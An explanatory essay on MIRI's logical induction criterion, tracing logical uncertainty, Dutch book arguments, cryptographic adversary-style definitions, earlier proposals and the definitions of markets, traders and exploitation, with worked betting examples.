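# Logical Induction as an Adversarial Definition of Good Reasoning

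## Uncertainty about unproved statements, and definitions by adversary

Logical induction is a mathematical definition of good reasoning about statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Researchers developed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of highly capable AI. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices at which anyone may buy or sell bets on mathematical sentences. Very roughly, the reasoning counts as good if no betting strategy that a computer can run in reasonable time makes unlimited money at those prices while risking only a limited amount. The researchers also gave an algorithm that meets this standard, but acknowledged that it is far too inefficient to use.

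The definition of logical induction borrows from a betting argument that philosophers have used since the 1920s to justify the laws of probability. It also has the same form as cryptographers' definitions of a secure code.

### Logical uncertainty

An observer who knows exactly which program a computer runs can still be unsure of its output. The input may depend on a coin toss that the observer did not see, or the program may work out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd, a calculation the observer has not done. Garrabrant and colleagues, who give this example, call the coin case empirical uncertainty and the π case *logical uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about what follows from facts one already has. The observer could work out the digit by thinking alone, but not how the coin landed.

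People deal with logical uncertainty constantly, and often well. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, asks for the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π. Nobody can compute it, and most people would put a probability of about one-tenth on each possible value, although the digit is not random. Asked whether some enormous number N is prime, a mathematician who has not checked it for divisors can reasonably answer "with probability about 1/ln N", which is roughly 1 in 230 for a hundred-digit number. People treat conjectures the same way. In 2016 the MIRI group's opening example was the Riemann hypothesis, for which mathematicians had plenty of evidence and no proof. If such a conjecture has a proof, the axioms of mathematics already settle it, but it is still sensible to be less than certain until the proof is found.

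Standard probability theory does not allow uncertainty about unproved statements like these. It requires that if A implies B, then Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B), because B holds in every case in which A does. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If φ is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ, because an implication with a true conclusion is true whatever its premise. A perfect Bayesian, meaning a reasoner whose degrees of belief always obey the laws of probability, must therefore be at least as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2. If φ is false, the same reasoning applied to "not φ" gives φ a probability of zero. In both cases the theory rules out one-tenth, the reasonable answer for someone who doesn't know the digit. Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of this problem back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950.

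That argument applies to the digits of π but not to a coin flip, even though "1 + 1 = 2 implies heads" is true whenever the coin has landed heads. A Bayesian who is unsure about the coin gives some probability to possibilities in which it landed tails. There is no possibility in which π has a different digit, because a finite calculation from the axioms of arithmetic proves what the digit is, and it would be a contradiction for the axioms to hold and the calculation to come out otherwise. Yuan gives the general result, which he credits to Haim Gaifman. If a reasoner is certain of some axioms and has coherent probabilities, meaning they obey the usual laws, then those probabilities amount to a distribution over the *models* of the axioms, the mathematical structures in which the axioms are true. Every theorem is true in every model, so every theorem gets probability 1, including the ones that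 would take longer than the age of the universe to prove. The reasoner can be uncertain only about sentences that the axioms leave undecided. Knowing every logical consequence of what one knows is called *logical omniscience*.

### The Dutch book argument

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti gave a rather good argument against the obvious response, which is to drop the problematic law or at least suspend it until somebody has proved the implication.

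The argument starts by tying belief to betting. According to Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, someone who is 70% confident of rain tomorrow should be willing to pay anything less than seven dollars for a bet that returns ten dollars if it rains and nothing otherwise. A Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supplement works through the case of a person who is 51% confident of some sentence and also 51% confident of its negation. That person will pay 51 cents for a one-dollar bet on each. The two bets cost $1.02 together and exactly one pays out, so the buyer loses two cents either way. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets like this, each acceptable to the reasoner at its own odds, that together guarantee a loss. De Finetti proved that any violation of the laws of probability exposes a reasoner to a Dutch book. A converse theorem from 1955 shows that a reasoner who obeys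 the laws is safe, with some care over which bets to allow.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* applies the recipe to logic. If H is a logical truth and the reasoner prices a one-dollar bet on H at q, less than a dollar, the bookmaker buys that bet from the reasoner. Since H must be true, the bookmaker is certain to collect the dollar and the reasoner is certain to lose 1 − q. The same argument applies to the digits of π. A reasoner who prices "the 87,653rd digit is a 7" at ten cents is certain to lose 90 cents if the digit is a 7. If it is not, the bookmaker sells the reasoner the bet, and the reasoner is certain to lose ten cents. The only safe price is one dollar if the statement is true and zero if it is false, so avoiding a sure loss requires logical omniscience.

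But the bookmaker doesn't know whether to buy or sell until somebody has worked out the digit. Ralph Kennedy and Charles Chihara objected in 1979 that making the book may require knowledge of some very complicated logical truth, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records. The entry also shows that the argument depends on what a "sure" loss means. If it means a loss that somebody can foresee, the reasoner with the ten-cent price doesn't face one until the calculation is done. If it means a loss that some mechanical test can identify, there is a different problem, since no general procedure exists for telling which sentences are logical truths. The argument reaches the conclusion that the reasoner must be logically omniscient by assuming that the bookmaker already is.

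Pettigrew's own repair, which builds on 1967 work by the philosopher Ian Hacking, changes what counts as a guaranteed loss rather than changing the bookmaker. A set of bets counts against a reasoner only if it loses in every world the reasoner has not yet ruled out, and a reasoner who has not done the relevant logic may not have ruled out some impossible worlds. In his example, someone has opinions about three sentences, A, B and C, but has not noticed that C is "A or B". They have not ruled out any of the eight combinations of true and false, so no degrees of belief are open to a Dutch book, and they may be surer of A than of C. Once they notice what C is, four combinations remain, and their confidence in C must be at least their confidence in A, at least their confidence in B, and at most the sum of the two. If they then learn that A and B cannot both be true, three combinations remain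 and their confidence in C must equal the sum.

This is a sensible account of how learning some logic should change one's beliefs, but it is a very weak standard for what to believe beforehand. A person who has done no calculation may put 99% on the 87,653rd digit being a 7, for no reason, and no Dutch book over the worlds still open to them will reveal a problem. Garrabrant and colleagues make the same objection to relaxing the law until a proof is found, since this doesn't answer the original question of how to assign probabilities before then. The classical argument requires logical omniscience, while the relaxed one requires almost nothing until the logic is done. Another option is to keep the bookmaker but limit how much the bookmaker can compute. Cryptographers had been doing something very similar since the early 1980s.

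### Security as a game

In public-key encryption, Bob publishes one key and keeps another secret. Anyone can encrypt a message to him with the public key, but only the secret key decrypts it. Early schemes such as RSA relied on functions that are easy to compute and seem hard to undo. Goldwasser and Micali (1984), in *Probabilistic Encryption*, pointed out that a scheme built on such a function can still be insecure. The function may be hard to undo on random numbers but easy on numbers that encode English sentences. It may also hide the message as a whole while leaking parts of it. They had in mind people playing cards over the telephone, where a code that reveals a card's suit ruins the game even if it hides the card's value.

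One could try listing the things that a code must hide, and the list would never end. Goldwasser and Micali instead asked that no opponent with limited computing power be able to find two messages whose encryptions that opponent can tell apart. Shoup (2004), in *Sequences of Games*, sets this out as a game between a challenger and an *adversary*, which is any algorithm within a stated resource limit that tries to break the scheme:

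1. The challenger generates a pair of keys and gives the adversary the public one.
2. The adversary picks two messages of the same length, m₀ and m₁.
3. The challenger tosses a fair coin to get a bit b, either 0 or 1, encrypts m_b, and hands over the result.
4. The adversary outputs a guess at b.

Blind guessing wins half the time, so Shoup defines the adversary's *advantage* as the distance between its chance of winning and one half, |Pr[the guess equals b] − 1/2|. The absolute value is there because an adversary that is reliably wrong becomes reliably right if its answers are reversed. The scheme is secure if every efficient adversary has negligible advantage. Both terms are defined relative to a security parameter k, which one can think of as the length of the key. An adversary is *efficient* if it runs in time polynomial in k. An advantage is *negligible* if, for every polynomial in k,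 it is smaller than one over that polynomial once k is large enough. For example, 2⁻ᵏ is negligible but 1/k¹⁰ is not. An efficient adversary can't make a negligible chance of success non-negligible by repeating an attack, because it can repeat the attack only polynomially many times, and a negligible chance multiplied by a polynomial is still negligible.

The definition rules out deterministic schemes, in which the same message under the same key always produces the same ciphertext. Dan Boneh and Victor Shoup give the attack in their textbook chapter *Public key encryption*. The adversary submits "attack" and "defend" and gets back a ciphertext c of one of them. It uses the public key to encrypt "attack" and compares the result with c, guessing 0 if they match and 1 if they do not. It is always right, because decryption would be impossible if both messages had the same ciphertext. Its advantage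 is 1/2, the maximum on this scale (the textbook's scale is twice as long, so the advantage there is 1). The adversary does not need to learn the secret key or invert the encryption function. Goldwasser and Micali observed that basic RSA fails this way.

Goldwasser and Micali's remedy was to randomize encryption, so that each message has many possible ciphertexts and an eavesdropper can't confirm a guess by encrypting it and comparing the results. The public key includes a number n, the product of two secret primes. To send a 0, the sender picks a random number and sends its square modulo n. To send a 1, the sender first multiplies that square by a published number that is not a square modulo n. An eavesdropper has to tell the squares from these non-squares without knowing the primes. Goldwasser and Micali assumed that this is hard and acknowledged that they could not prove it.

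They did prove that, under that assumption, nobody can efficiently win the game. Their proof is a *reduction*, a proof that turns any violation of a desired property into a successful attack of a kind already ruled out. Anyone who accepts that no such attack exists must then accept the property, without examining individual attempts to violate it.

Reductions also show why such a simple game is useful. Encryption should prevent an eavesdropper from learning anything useful about the message, a property that Goldwasser and Micali named *semantic security*. The game never mentions this property, but Dodis and Ruhl (1999), in *GM-Security and Semantic Security Revisited*, give a short proof that security in the game implies it, at least for facts about a message whose value the eavesdropper could check. Suppose an eavesdropper can look at a ciphertext and guess some such fact, such as whether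 the message mentions money, with a success rate that beats the best blind guess by some margin. A player can then run the eavesdropper on the ciphertext and name whichever of the two candidate messages fits the answer, tossing a coin if both fit or neither does. For some pair of messages, this wins with probability at least one half plus half the margin. So if nobody can efficiently win the game, no such eavesdropper exists for any fact of this kind. A single condition, stated in terms of an opponent, therefore rules out an endless list of leaks. The MIRI group hoped for something similar with good reasoning, where the list of desirable properties is also long.

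### Deconfusion and agent foundations

The digits of π are a slightly odd subject for an institute worried about dangerous AI. MIRI calls its reason for studying them *deconfusion*, and its fullest public explanation is a strategy update dated 22 November 2018. Several staff members wrote the update together, and Nate Soares, who co-wrote the logical induction paper, signed it. He describes deconfusion as making it possible to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense".

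Soares's example is infinity. At the age of ten he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if one subtracted infinity from both sides, which seems to give 8 = 0. He writes that the best mathematicians of 1700 were no better off. By twenty he was no longer confused, because Georg Cantor and other later mathematicians had worked out concepts that he could learn. Cantor called two collections the same size when their members can be paired off with none left over. This definition makes it clear that adding eight things to an endless list leaves its size unchanged, and that "infinity minus infinity" has no single answer, since it depends on which members one takes away. Soares stresses that this kind of clarity passes from person to person, so people can use it without being as clever as Cantor.

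He thinks the words people use about advanced AI are about as poorly defined as "infinity" was around 1700. He would have to be careful not to talk nonsense himself if he were asked exactly what "optimization" means, or what it would be to "aim" a powerful system at a task. In his view, this matters because engineers can build such systems without clear concepts. Evolution produced human minds by blind selection for reproductive success, and humans then invented birth control. If AI developers also get to powerful systems by trial and error, those systems may pursue something other than what the developers selected for. AI alignment is the field that tries to prevent this, and MIRI believed the field could not even state its central problem precisely. The update mentions an analogy by Eliezer Yudkowsky, also of MIRI, about people who try to reach the Moon before anyone has worked out Newtonian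 mechanics or calculus. With better theory they would still have to build a rocket, but they would at least know what they were trying to do.

*Agent foundations* is the research program that grew from this outlook. It seeks mathematical accounts of reasoning, decision and self-reference in capable agents, and MIRI set it out in a 2014 agenda titled "Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests". Soares describes much of the work as being about agents that are smaller than the world they live in and must reason about themselves. Such agents cannot avoid logical uncertainty. Because they are part of the world, they cannot compute everything that follows from what they know about it, and when they try to predict what their own programs will do next, they are in the same position as the observer with the π-computing machine.

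Unlike the encryption game, Soares's definition of deconfusion gives an outsider no way to check that a topic is no longer confused. He concedes that the evidence for MIRI's progress consisted mostly of abstract arguments, with few demonstrations. He counts logical induction among the institute's successes, but he was writing two years after the paper appeared, so his description is not evidence that its authors set out with the word "deconfusion" in mind. The paper says more plainly that it was not clear what would count as a satisfactory solution for logical uncertainty, a difficulty that any cryptographer of the early 1980s would have recognized.

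## Earlier attempts to define good reasoning about logic

Goldwasser and Micali could replace an endless list of leaks with a single game because they knew what an eavesdropper had to be unable to do. Researchers on logical uncertainty had no such game. In *New report* (2015), a blog post about a paper by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, MIRI acknowledged that there was no satisfactory theory of the subject yet. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, researchers instead listed properties that a good reasoner should have and looked for conflicts among them. Most proposals since 1950 satisfy some of these properties and fail badly on others.

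### Weakening coherence

I. J. Good proposed a weaker form of coherence in 1950 that a reasoner with limited time could satisfy. Ian Hacking proposed a different weakening in 1967, along with the relaxed Dutch book argument that Pettigrew later built on. In 2014, Paul Christiano similarly relaxed the law that Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B) whenever A implies B, so that it applies only once somebody has proved the implication.

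All three proposals face the same objection as Pettigrew's repair. They allow a reasoner to assign a probability of 10% to an unknown digit of π having a particular value, but they also allow 99%, so the reasoner needs some other criterion to choose between them. The statistician Leonard Savage was already asking for such a criterion in 1967, when he wanted probabilities for unknown digits of π to match how often such digits occur.

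### Coherence in the limit

In 1964, Haim Gaifman studied ways to assign probabilities to every sentence of a formal language while keeping the laws of probability intact. Every theorem gets probability 1, and if the axioms prove that two sentences cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other holds is the sum of their probabilities. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) describes such an assignment as what a reasoner would believe after thinking forever, having proved everything provable and reached consistent probabilities for whatever the axioms leave open. It gives no guidance to a reasoner who has to answer in limited time.

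In 2012 Abram Demski proposed algorithms that approach a coherent assignment step by step. His example starts from the axioms and builds a complete theory by drawing sentences at random, with simpler ones more likely, and keeping each one that is consistent with those already kept. The probability of a sentence is its chance of ending up in the finished theory. No program can test consistency perfectly, but one can search longer and longer proofs for contradictions, and its estimates converge to these probabilities.

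Convergence is a weak requirement because it puts almost no constraint on the estimates along the way. As *Inductive Coherence* (which Demski co-wrote) points out, an algorithm could give a theorem arbitrary probabilities until it finds the proof, switch to 1, and still be coherent in the limit. If the theorem is about the output of a long computation, the algorithm might not give a sensible probability until it has run the computation, when an estimate is no longer needed.

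Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, wanted more from the limit itself. They had a wish-list, which included the ability to confirm universal claims. To get this they imposed a condition that goes back to Gaifman:

P(for every x, ψ(x)) = limit, as n grows, of P(ψ(0) and ψ(1) and … and ψ(n)).

A reasoner who becomes sure of all the instances together must then become sure of the general claim. *Logical Induction* (2016) calls the corresponding property *Gaifman inductivity*. It requires a reasoner's belief in a universal claim to approach certainty as the instances it has seen approach all of them. Hutter and colleagues proved that probabilities with all the properties they wanted exist, but no algorithm can even approximate them.

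### Why certainty about universal claims is so expensive

The claim that a program runs forever is universal, because it means that for every n the program is still running after n steps. Anyone can check an instance by running the program for n steps. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that, for any reasonable system of axioms, some programs run forever but the axioms never prove it. Gaifman inductivity requires a reasoner to become certain that such a program never halts.

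*Non-dogmatism*, another popular item on these lists, forbids certainty without proof. The axioms do not refute "this program eventually halts", so a non-dogmatic reasoner must assign it a positive probability forever, which contradicts Gaifman's condition. Hutter and colleagues knew this and adopted a weaker form of non-dogmatism that is compatible with the condition.

At a MIRI workshop in July 2013, Will Sawin and Demski proved that even this compromise rules out computable approximation. MIRI's *New report* (2014) states that if a reasoner becomes certain of true universal claims and has some plausible coherence properties, it must assign arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short true statements of the form "for every x there is a y".

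One such statement is "program q halts on every input", since it means that for every input there is a number of steps after which q stops. Suppose an algorithm publishes probabilities each day, and they converge to a limit with Gaifman inductivity.

- If q runs forever on some input, then "q runs forever on that input" is a true universal claim. Its probability goes to 1, so the probability that q halts on every input goes to 0.
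- If q does halt on every input, even a weak form of non-dogmatism requires the limit to be above 0.

The limit would then be positive for exactly those programs that halt on every input. A limit is positive when, from some day on, the published number never falls below some fixed positive fraction. Computability theory shows that no condition of the form "from some day on, every daily check succeeds" holds for exactly the programs that halt on every input. So some program halts on every input even though the limiting probability that it does so is zero.

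Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, show that a probability function obeying Gaifman's two requirements for Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, must give probability 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one. This leaves no uncertainty for the probabilities to represent. The axioms prove every true claim of the form "this program halts", so all such claims get probability 1. The full Gaifman condition then fixes the probabilities of sentences with one more layer of "for every" or "there is", then the next layer, and so on. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic defines the set of arithmetical truths, so no algorithm can produce these probabilities, even as the limit of an endless series of revisions.

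Without the Gaifman condition, an algorithm can approach a coherent assignment but still cannot compute one. Mercier and colleagues build a coherent assignment by going through all sentences in order. They accept each one unless the sentences accepted so far refute it, in which case they accept its negation. Accepted sentences get probability 1 and the rest get 0, and a weighted average of several such assignments gives intermediate values. An algorithm can approach these numbers by revising its guesses as it finds refutations. If it could compute them, or any other coherent assignment, a program could go through the sentences and always choose a side that keeps the joint probability of its choices above zero. The program would then write out a complete and consistent extension of Peano arithmetic, which is impossible by Gödel's theorem.

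The theorem just described is compatible with logical induction, which Mercier and colleagues do not discuss. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices. A program computes the prices for each day, so by the theorem they must break the laws of probability somewhere. Only the limit of the sequence is coherent, and no program computes the limit.

Mercier and colleagues object to probabilities that exist only as limits, because at no finite stage does one know how close the current guess is. Part of this complaint applies to logical induction, since Garrabrant and colleagues concede that their convergence bounds are poor. Unlike coherence in the limit, however, their criterion also constrains the daily prices.

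No method can have all four properties, so "Logical Induction" (2016) gives up Gaifman inductivity. It keeps coherence in the limit, non-dogmatism and computability, which any practical method needs. The loss seems modest, because coherence in the limit already brings the probability of a universal claim to 1 if the axioms prove it. Permanent doubt remains only about universal claims that the axioms cannot prove.

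### Three partial definitions from MIRI

Knowing which properties conflict does not tell anyone how to assign a probability of one-tenth to a claim about a digit of π. Scott Garrabrant and several collaborators worked on this problem in 2015 and early 2016 and produced three definitions that each captured part of what they wanted.

In *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*, Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015) began with a sequence of fast-growing numbers, written 3↑ⁿ3. The first is 3³ = 27. The second is 3 to the power 27, which is 7,625,597,484,987. The third is a tower of exponents containing that many 3s, and nobody is ever likely to know its first digit. They asked what probability a reasoner should give to that digit being a 1.

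Every number in the sequence 3↑ⁿ3 is a power of 3, and the first digits of powers of 3 follow Benford's law, under which the digit d comes first with frequency log₁₀(1 + 1/d). For d = 1 this is log₁₀ 2, or about 30.1%, and six of the first twenty powers of 3 begin with a 1. The law holds because the base-10 logarithm of 3ᵏ is k times log₁₀ 3, and its fractional part spreads evenly between 0 and 1 as k grows. The first digit is a 1 exactly when that fractional part is below log₁₀ 2. An algorithm passes the *Benford test* if it runs within a given time limit and its probability for "the first digit of 3↑ⁿ3 is a 1" converges to log₁₀ 2 as n grows.

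A program that always answers 0.30103 also passes, so the team generalized the test. Suppose a sequence of sentences is true with overall frequency p. A program W tries to pick out a subsequence on which the frequency is different. The sequence is an *irreducible pattern* if there is a constant c such that, for every sufficiently fast W and every m from 3 up,

|r(m, W) − p| < c · k(W) · √(log log m) / √m,

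where r(m, W) is the share of true sentences among the first m that W picks, and k(W) is the length of W in bits. Independent flips of a biased coin would almost surely stay within such a bound. An algorithm passes the generalized test if it converges to p on every irreducible pattern. The team gave an algorithm that does this, roughly by looking for a probability that matches the observed frequency of truth in simple classes containing the sentence. Whether the 3↑ⁿ3 sequence is itself irreducible is an assumption, though a very plausible one.

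The test therefore requires the statistical learning that relaxed coherence lacked, and it uses a class of time-limited opponents. But those opponents attack the sequence of sentences, not the reasoner's beliefs about it. The algorithm also isn't guaranteed to settle on a probability for sentences that the axioms leave undecided. The team left open whether any algorithm could pass the generalized test and also converge to coherent probabilities.

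*Inductive coherence* went after the logical relations. The definition considers sequences of sentences that a program can list in polynomial time, and looks at the probability Mₙ(φₙ) that the algorithm gives on round n to the nth sentence. There are three conditions:

1. The probability of a contradiction goes to 0.
2. If each φₙ provably implies the next, Mₙ(φₙ) converges.
3. If, for every n, the axioms prove that exactly one of φₙ, ψₙ and χₙ is true, then Mₙ(φₙ) + Mₙ(ψₙ) + Mₙ(χₙ) converges to 1.

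Because of the third condition, a reasoner that meets the definition comes to trust a quick method of generating theorems long before it could find the proofs. Suppose every φₙ is a theorem, and ψₙ and χₙ are both a plain contradiction. For every n, the axioms then prove that exactly one of the three is true. The probabilities of the contradictions go to 0, so Mₙ(φₙ) must go to 1, even if the length of the shortest proof of φₙ grows faster than exponentially with n. The paper shows that all three conditions are satisfied by a variant of Demski's algorithm that draws random programs instead of random sentences and treats their outputs as claims about what is true.

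This added the speed that coherence in the limit lacked, and made polynomial time the measure of which patterns count. But *Inductive Coherence* admits there is no reason to expect such a reasoner to assign a probability of 10% to a distant digit of π being a 7. The conditions make the probabilities of the ten possible digits add up to 1, but a reasoner convinced that the digit is a 7 can satisfy that too.

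The third attempt, *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016), treated the problem as one of choosing among rival forecasters. A learner sees the results of small computations and predicts those of larger ones, so it waits longer and longer to find out whether it was right. Forecasters are usually judged by their *regret*, which is their total error minus that of the best rival. This measure is unreliable when the delays keep growing.

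Their example is a series of fair coins. Forecasters predict the first coin once, the second ten times, the third a hundred times and so on, and they see a coin's result only after making all their predictions about it. The best forecast is always 50%, which gives a squared error of 1/4 per prediction. A gambler who always predicts heads with certainty has an error of 0 if the coin lands heads and 1 if it lands tails. The latest coin accounts for about nine-tenths of all predictions so far, so each time it lands heads, the gambler's average error drops to a tenth or less, which beats a forecaster who always says 50%. If forecasters are also compared with a second gambler who always predicts tails, no forecaster's average regret can go to zero.

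The paper's algorithm, EvOp, compares forecasters only on predictions that each of them made after learning the result of the previous one, which here means one prediction per coin. It provably converges to the best possible predictions if one of the forecasters already makes them, but there is no guarantee if all of them are merely good. It converges very slowly (the authors say that calling their bounds weak "is an understatement"), and nothing makes the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 1. Still, this definition is the closest in form to the later criterion, because it judges a reasoner against a whole class of competitors while results are still outstanding. The later criterion rules out the gamblers' strategy of staking ever larger sums to recover losses by counting winnings only if the possible losses stay limited.

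In MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems*, Soares called inductive coherence and the work on delays perhaps the institute's most significant results of the past year. But the methods for learning logical relations did not seem to help with learning frequencies, or vice versa. He left open whether one algorithm could do both.

### The seventeen desiderata

The logical induction paper answered that question later in 2016. It also collected the wishes of the earlier literature into a numbered list:

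1. **Computable approximability.** A program can carry out the method.
2. **Coherence in the limit.** The beliefs that the reasoner approaches obey the laws of probability.
3. **Approximate coherence.** Its beliefs along the way nearly obey them, even before the proofs arrive.
4. **Learning of statistical patterns.** Without better information, probabilities match how often similar claims are true.
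5. **Calibration.** About 30% of the claims given a probability of 30% are true.
6. **Non-dogmatism.** There is no certainty without proof.
7. **Uniform non-dogmatism.** Every consistent theory whose axioms a program can list gets some probability, even if it has infinitely many axioms.
8. **Universal inductivity.** Given enough time, the reasoner does as well as the universal semimeasure, an ideal but uncomputable predictor based on Ray Solomonoff's work.
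9. **Approximate Bayesianism.** Conditional probabilities roughly obey Bayes' theorem.
10. **Introspection.** A reasoner who knows something also knows that she knows it.
11. **Self-trust.** She expects her future beliefs to be more accurate than her present ones.
12. **Approximate inexploitability.** Nobody can run a Dutch book against the reasoner in practice.
13. **Gaifman inductivity.** Belief in a universal claim approaches certainty as the reasoner sees all its instances.
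14. **Efficiency.** The algorithm is fast enough to use.
15. **Decision rationality.** It concentrates its effort on claims that matter to a decision.
16. **Counterpossible questions.** It gives sensible answers about what would follow if something impossible were true.
17. **Use of old evidence.** A new theory gets credit for explaining facts already known, as general relativity did for the orbit of Mercury.

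Garrabrant and colleagues designed their algorithm to meet only numbers 1 and 12. Hacking had called for a weaker Dutch book condition, as had the philosopher Ellery Eells in 1990. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued in 2013 that any account of logical uncertainty would need complexity theory, which studies how much computation a problem takes. The 2016 paper combines the two ideas by allowing only bookmakers whose strategies a program can generate in polynomial time.

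Numbers 2 to 11 then followed as theorems. The algorithm cannot meet number 13, it fails 14 and 15, and the authors call its performance on 16 and 17 "interesting but unclear". They take the ten theorems as evidence that their criterion captures part of good reasoning, much as the classical Dutch book argument supports the laws of probability. This is fair, but the count of ten overstates the result a little, because the authors drew up the list and chose the formal version of each item, and some items, such as 6 and 7, overlap heavily. They also concede that people can disagree about how well the algorithm does on properties that it achieves only in the limit, or with errors that shrink very slowly.

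## What the logical induction criterion says

All ten theorems follow from one condition. A market satisfies the *logical induction criterion* relative to a deductive process if no efficiently computable trader exploits the market relative to that process. Garrabrant and colleagues call such a market a *logical inductor*. The condition depends almost entirely on how its terms are defined, and "exploits" covers some cases that people wouldn't ordinarily call making money.

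### Prices, proofs and plausible worlds

A *market* is a computable sequence of price lists, one for each day. Every sentence φ of a formal language has a price Pₙ(φ) on day n, a fraction between 0 and 1. A share of φ is worth one dollar if φ is true and nothing if it is false. If Pₙ(φ) = 0.75, the reasoner gives φ a probability of 75% on day n and will buy or sell any number of shares at 75 cents. The prices need not be reasonable. For example, a market may price every sentence at 50 cents forever, or price both a sentence and its negation at 90 cents.

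The definition tracks beliefs by day because a reasoner with limited time changes her mind as she thinks. Most people know at once that 1 + 1 is even, but they have to count the ones in a long sum of ones to know whether it is even. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore picture the reasoner filling in a spreadsheet with a row for each sentence and a column for each day. Her beliefs on a given day are the numbers she has written in that day's column, not the ones she could have worked out with more time.

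The facts come from a *deductive process*, a computable procedure that outputs a finite set of sentences Dₙ on each day n and never retracts any, so D₁ ⊆ D₂ ⊆ D₃ ⊆ ⋯. In the standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. A deductive process could also be a community of mathematicians who add machine-checked proofs to a public database.

A *world* assigns true or false to every sentence. It is *plausible* on day n if it respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes everything in Dₙ true. A plausible world can be mathematically impossible. It must make exactly one of A and "not A" true, but it treats an equation, or any claim that begins "for every x", as a single unit. Only the deductive process links the truth values of different units. Until it has output the relevant theorems, the 87,653rd digit of π is both a 7 and an 8 in some plausible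 world. Each day's output amounts to something like "statement 92,305 or statement 19,666 is true, and statement 8,517 is false".

This notion is weak enough for a program to apply. Given truth values for a finite list of sentences, it can check whether they fit with Dₙ, though not whether they fit with every theorem.

### Traders

A *trader* is a sequence of trading strategies T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on. The strategy for day n has the form

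Tₙ = ξ₁·(φ₁ − Pₙ(φ₁)) + … + ξₖ·(φₖ − Pₙ(φₖ)).

Each bracket stands for buying one share of φᵢ at the day's price, Pₙ(φᵢ). The coefficient ξᵢ is the number of shares. If it is negative, the trader sells shares, receiving cash now and owing a dollar per share if φᵢ is true. Suppose φ costs 40 cents and ψ costs 30. A trader that buys three shares of φ and sells two of ψ pays $1.20 and receives 60 cents, so its holdings are 3φ − 2ψ − 0.60.

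The coefficients are formulas that can refer to any price up to and including the current day's. A trader may build them from prices, fractions, addition, multiplication, the larger of two quantities, and the reciprocal of any quantity that is at least 1. For instance, a trader with the coefficient max(0, P₆(φ) − P₇(ψ)) buys more shares the further the price of φ on day 6 was above the price of ψ on day 7. If those prices were 50 and 20 cents, the trader buys 0.3 shares. All such formulas vary continuously with the prices, so a trader can't switch abruptly from buying to selling when a price crosses 50 cents. The existence proof relies on this continuity.

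A trader is *efficiently computable* if a program can write down Tₙ in time polynomial in n. *Logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes*, by a member of the group, calls this choice of limit "rather arbitrary". The limit covers the time taken to write the formulas, in which the current prices appear as unknowns. The market itself may need far longer to work out those prices. A trader also gets more time every day, so it can wait until it has time to work out a difficult question, then bet if the price is still wrong.

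### Net worth and exploitation

At the moment of a trade, the shares are worth exactly what the trader paid. Whether the trade was good depends on which sentences are true, and that differs between plausible worlds.

Suppose "1 + 1 = 2" costs 90 cents although the deductive process has already proved it, its negation costs 5 cents, and some conjecture costs 98 cents. A trader buys four shares of the first, sells three of the second and sells one of the conjecture. It pays $3.60 and receives $1.13, so it has spent $2.47 overall. In every plausible world, the four shares are worth $4 and the trader owes nothing on the negation. If the conjecture is true, it owes a dollar and is 53 cents ahead. If the conjecture is false, it is $1.53 ahead. The trader's net worth therefore has one value in each plausible world. W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) denotes its net worth on day n in world W, where each share is worth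 a dollar if its sentence is true in W and nothing otherwise.

*Exploitation* takes all of these assessments together, over all days:

{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n = 1, 2, 3, … and W is plausible on day n }.

The trader exploits the market if this set is bounded below but not bounded above. Bounded below means that the trader's losses never exceed some fixed sum, say $100, in any world that is plausible on any day. Not bounded above means that, for every sum however large, the trader's winnings exceed it in some world that is plausible on some day.

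### Three markets that fail

The simplest failure is a market that charges 50 cents for "1 + 1 = 2" every day forever. A trader buys one share a day. Suppose the proof appears on day 11. By day 10 the trader has spent $5, and in some plausible world it has lost all of it. From day 11, the statement is true in every plausible world. The trader then holds 11 shares, which cost $5.50 and are worth $11, and each further day adds 50 cents to its net worth. On day 1,000 it is $500 ahead. Its losses never exceed $5 and its gains have no limit, so it exploits the market.

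In that example, the reasoner could pay out a dollar per share when the proof arrives, but a trader can also exploit a reasoner that never has to pay. Let φ and ψ be sentences that Peano arithmetic leaves undecided, although it does prove "φ or ψ". A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in all. Once "φ or ψ" appears in the deductive process, at least one of the two sentences is true in every plausible world. The shares are worth $10 if one is true and $20 if both are, so the trader is at least $5 ahead in every plausible world, even though the deductive process will never prove either sentence and no payment will ever be due. If the market keeps these prices, the trader can repeat the purchase every day and gain at least $5 each time.

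A trader can exploit some pricing errors without knowing what the sentences are about. Every plausible world gives φ and "not not φ" the same truth value, so their prices should agree. Let d be the price of "not not φ" minus the price of φ. The trader buys d shares of φ and sells d shares of "not not φ". If φ costs 40 cents and "not not φ" costs 60, it buys a fifth of a share for 8 cents and sells a fifth of a share for 12. The payouts on the two trades cancel in every plausible world, so it keeps the 4 cents. If φ costs more, d is negative, and the same formula has the trader sell φ and buy "not not φ". The profit is d² in both cases, which is never negative.

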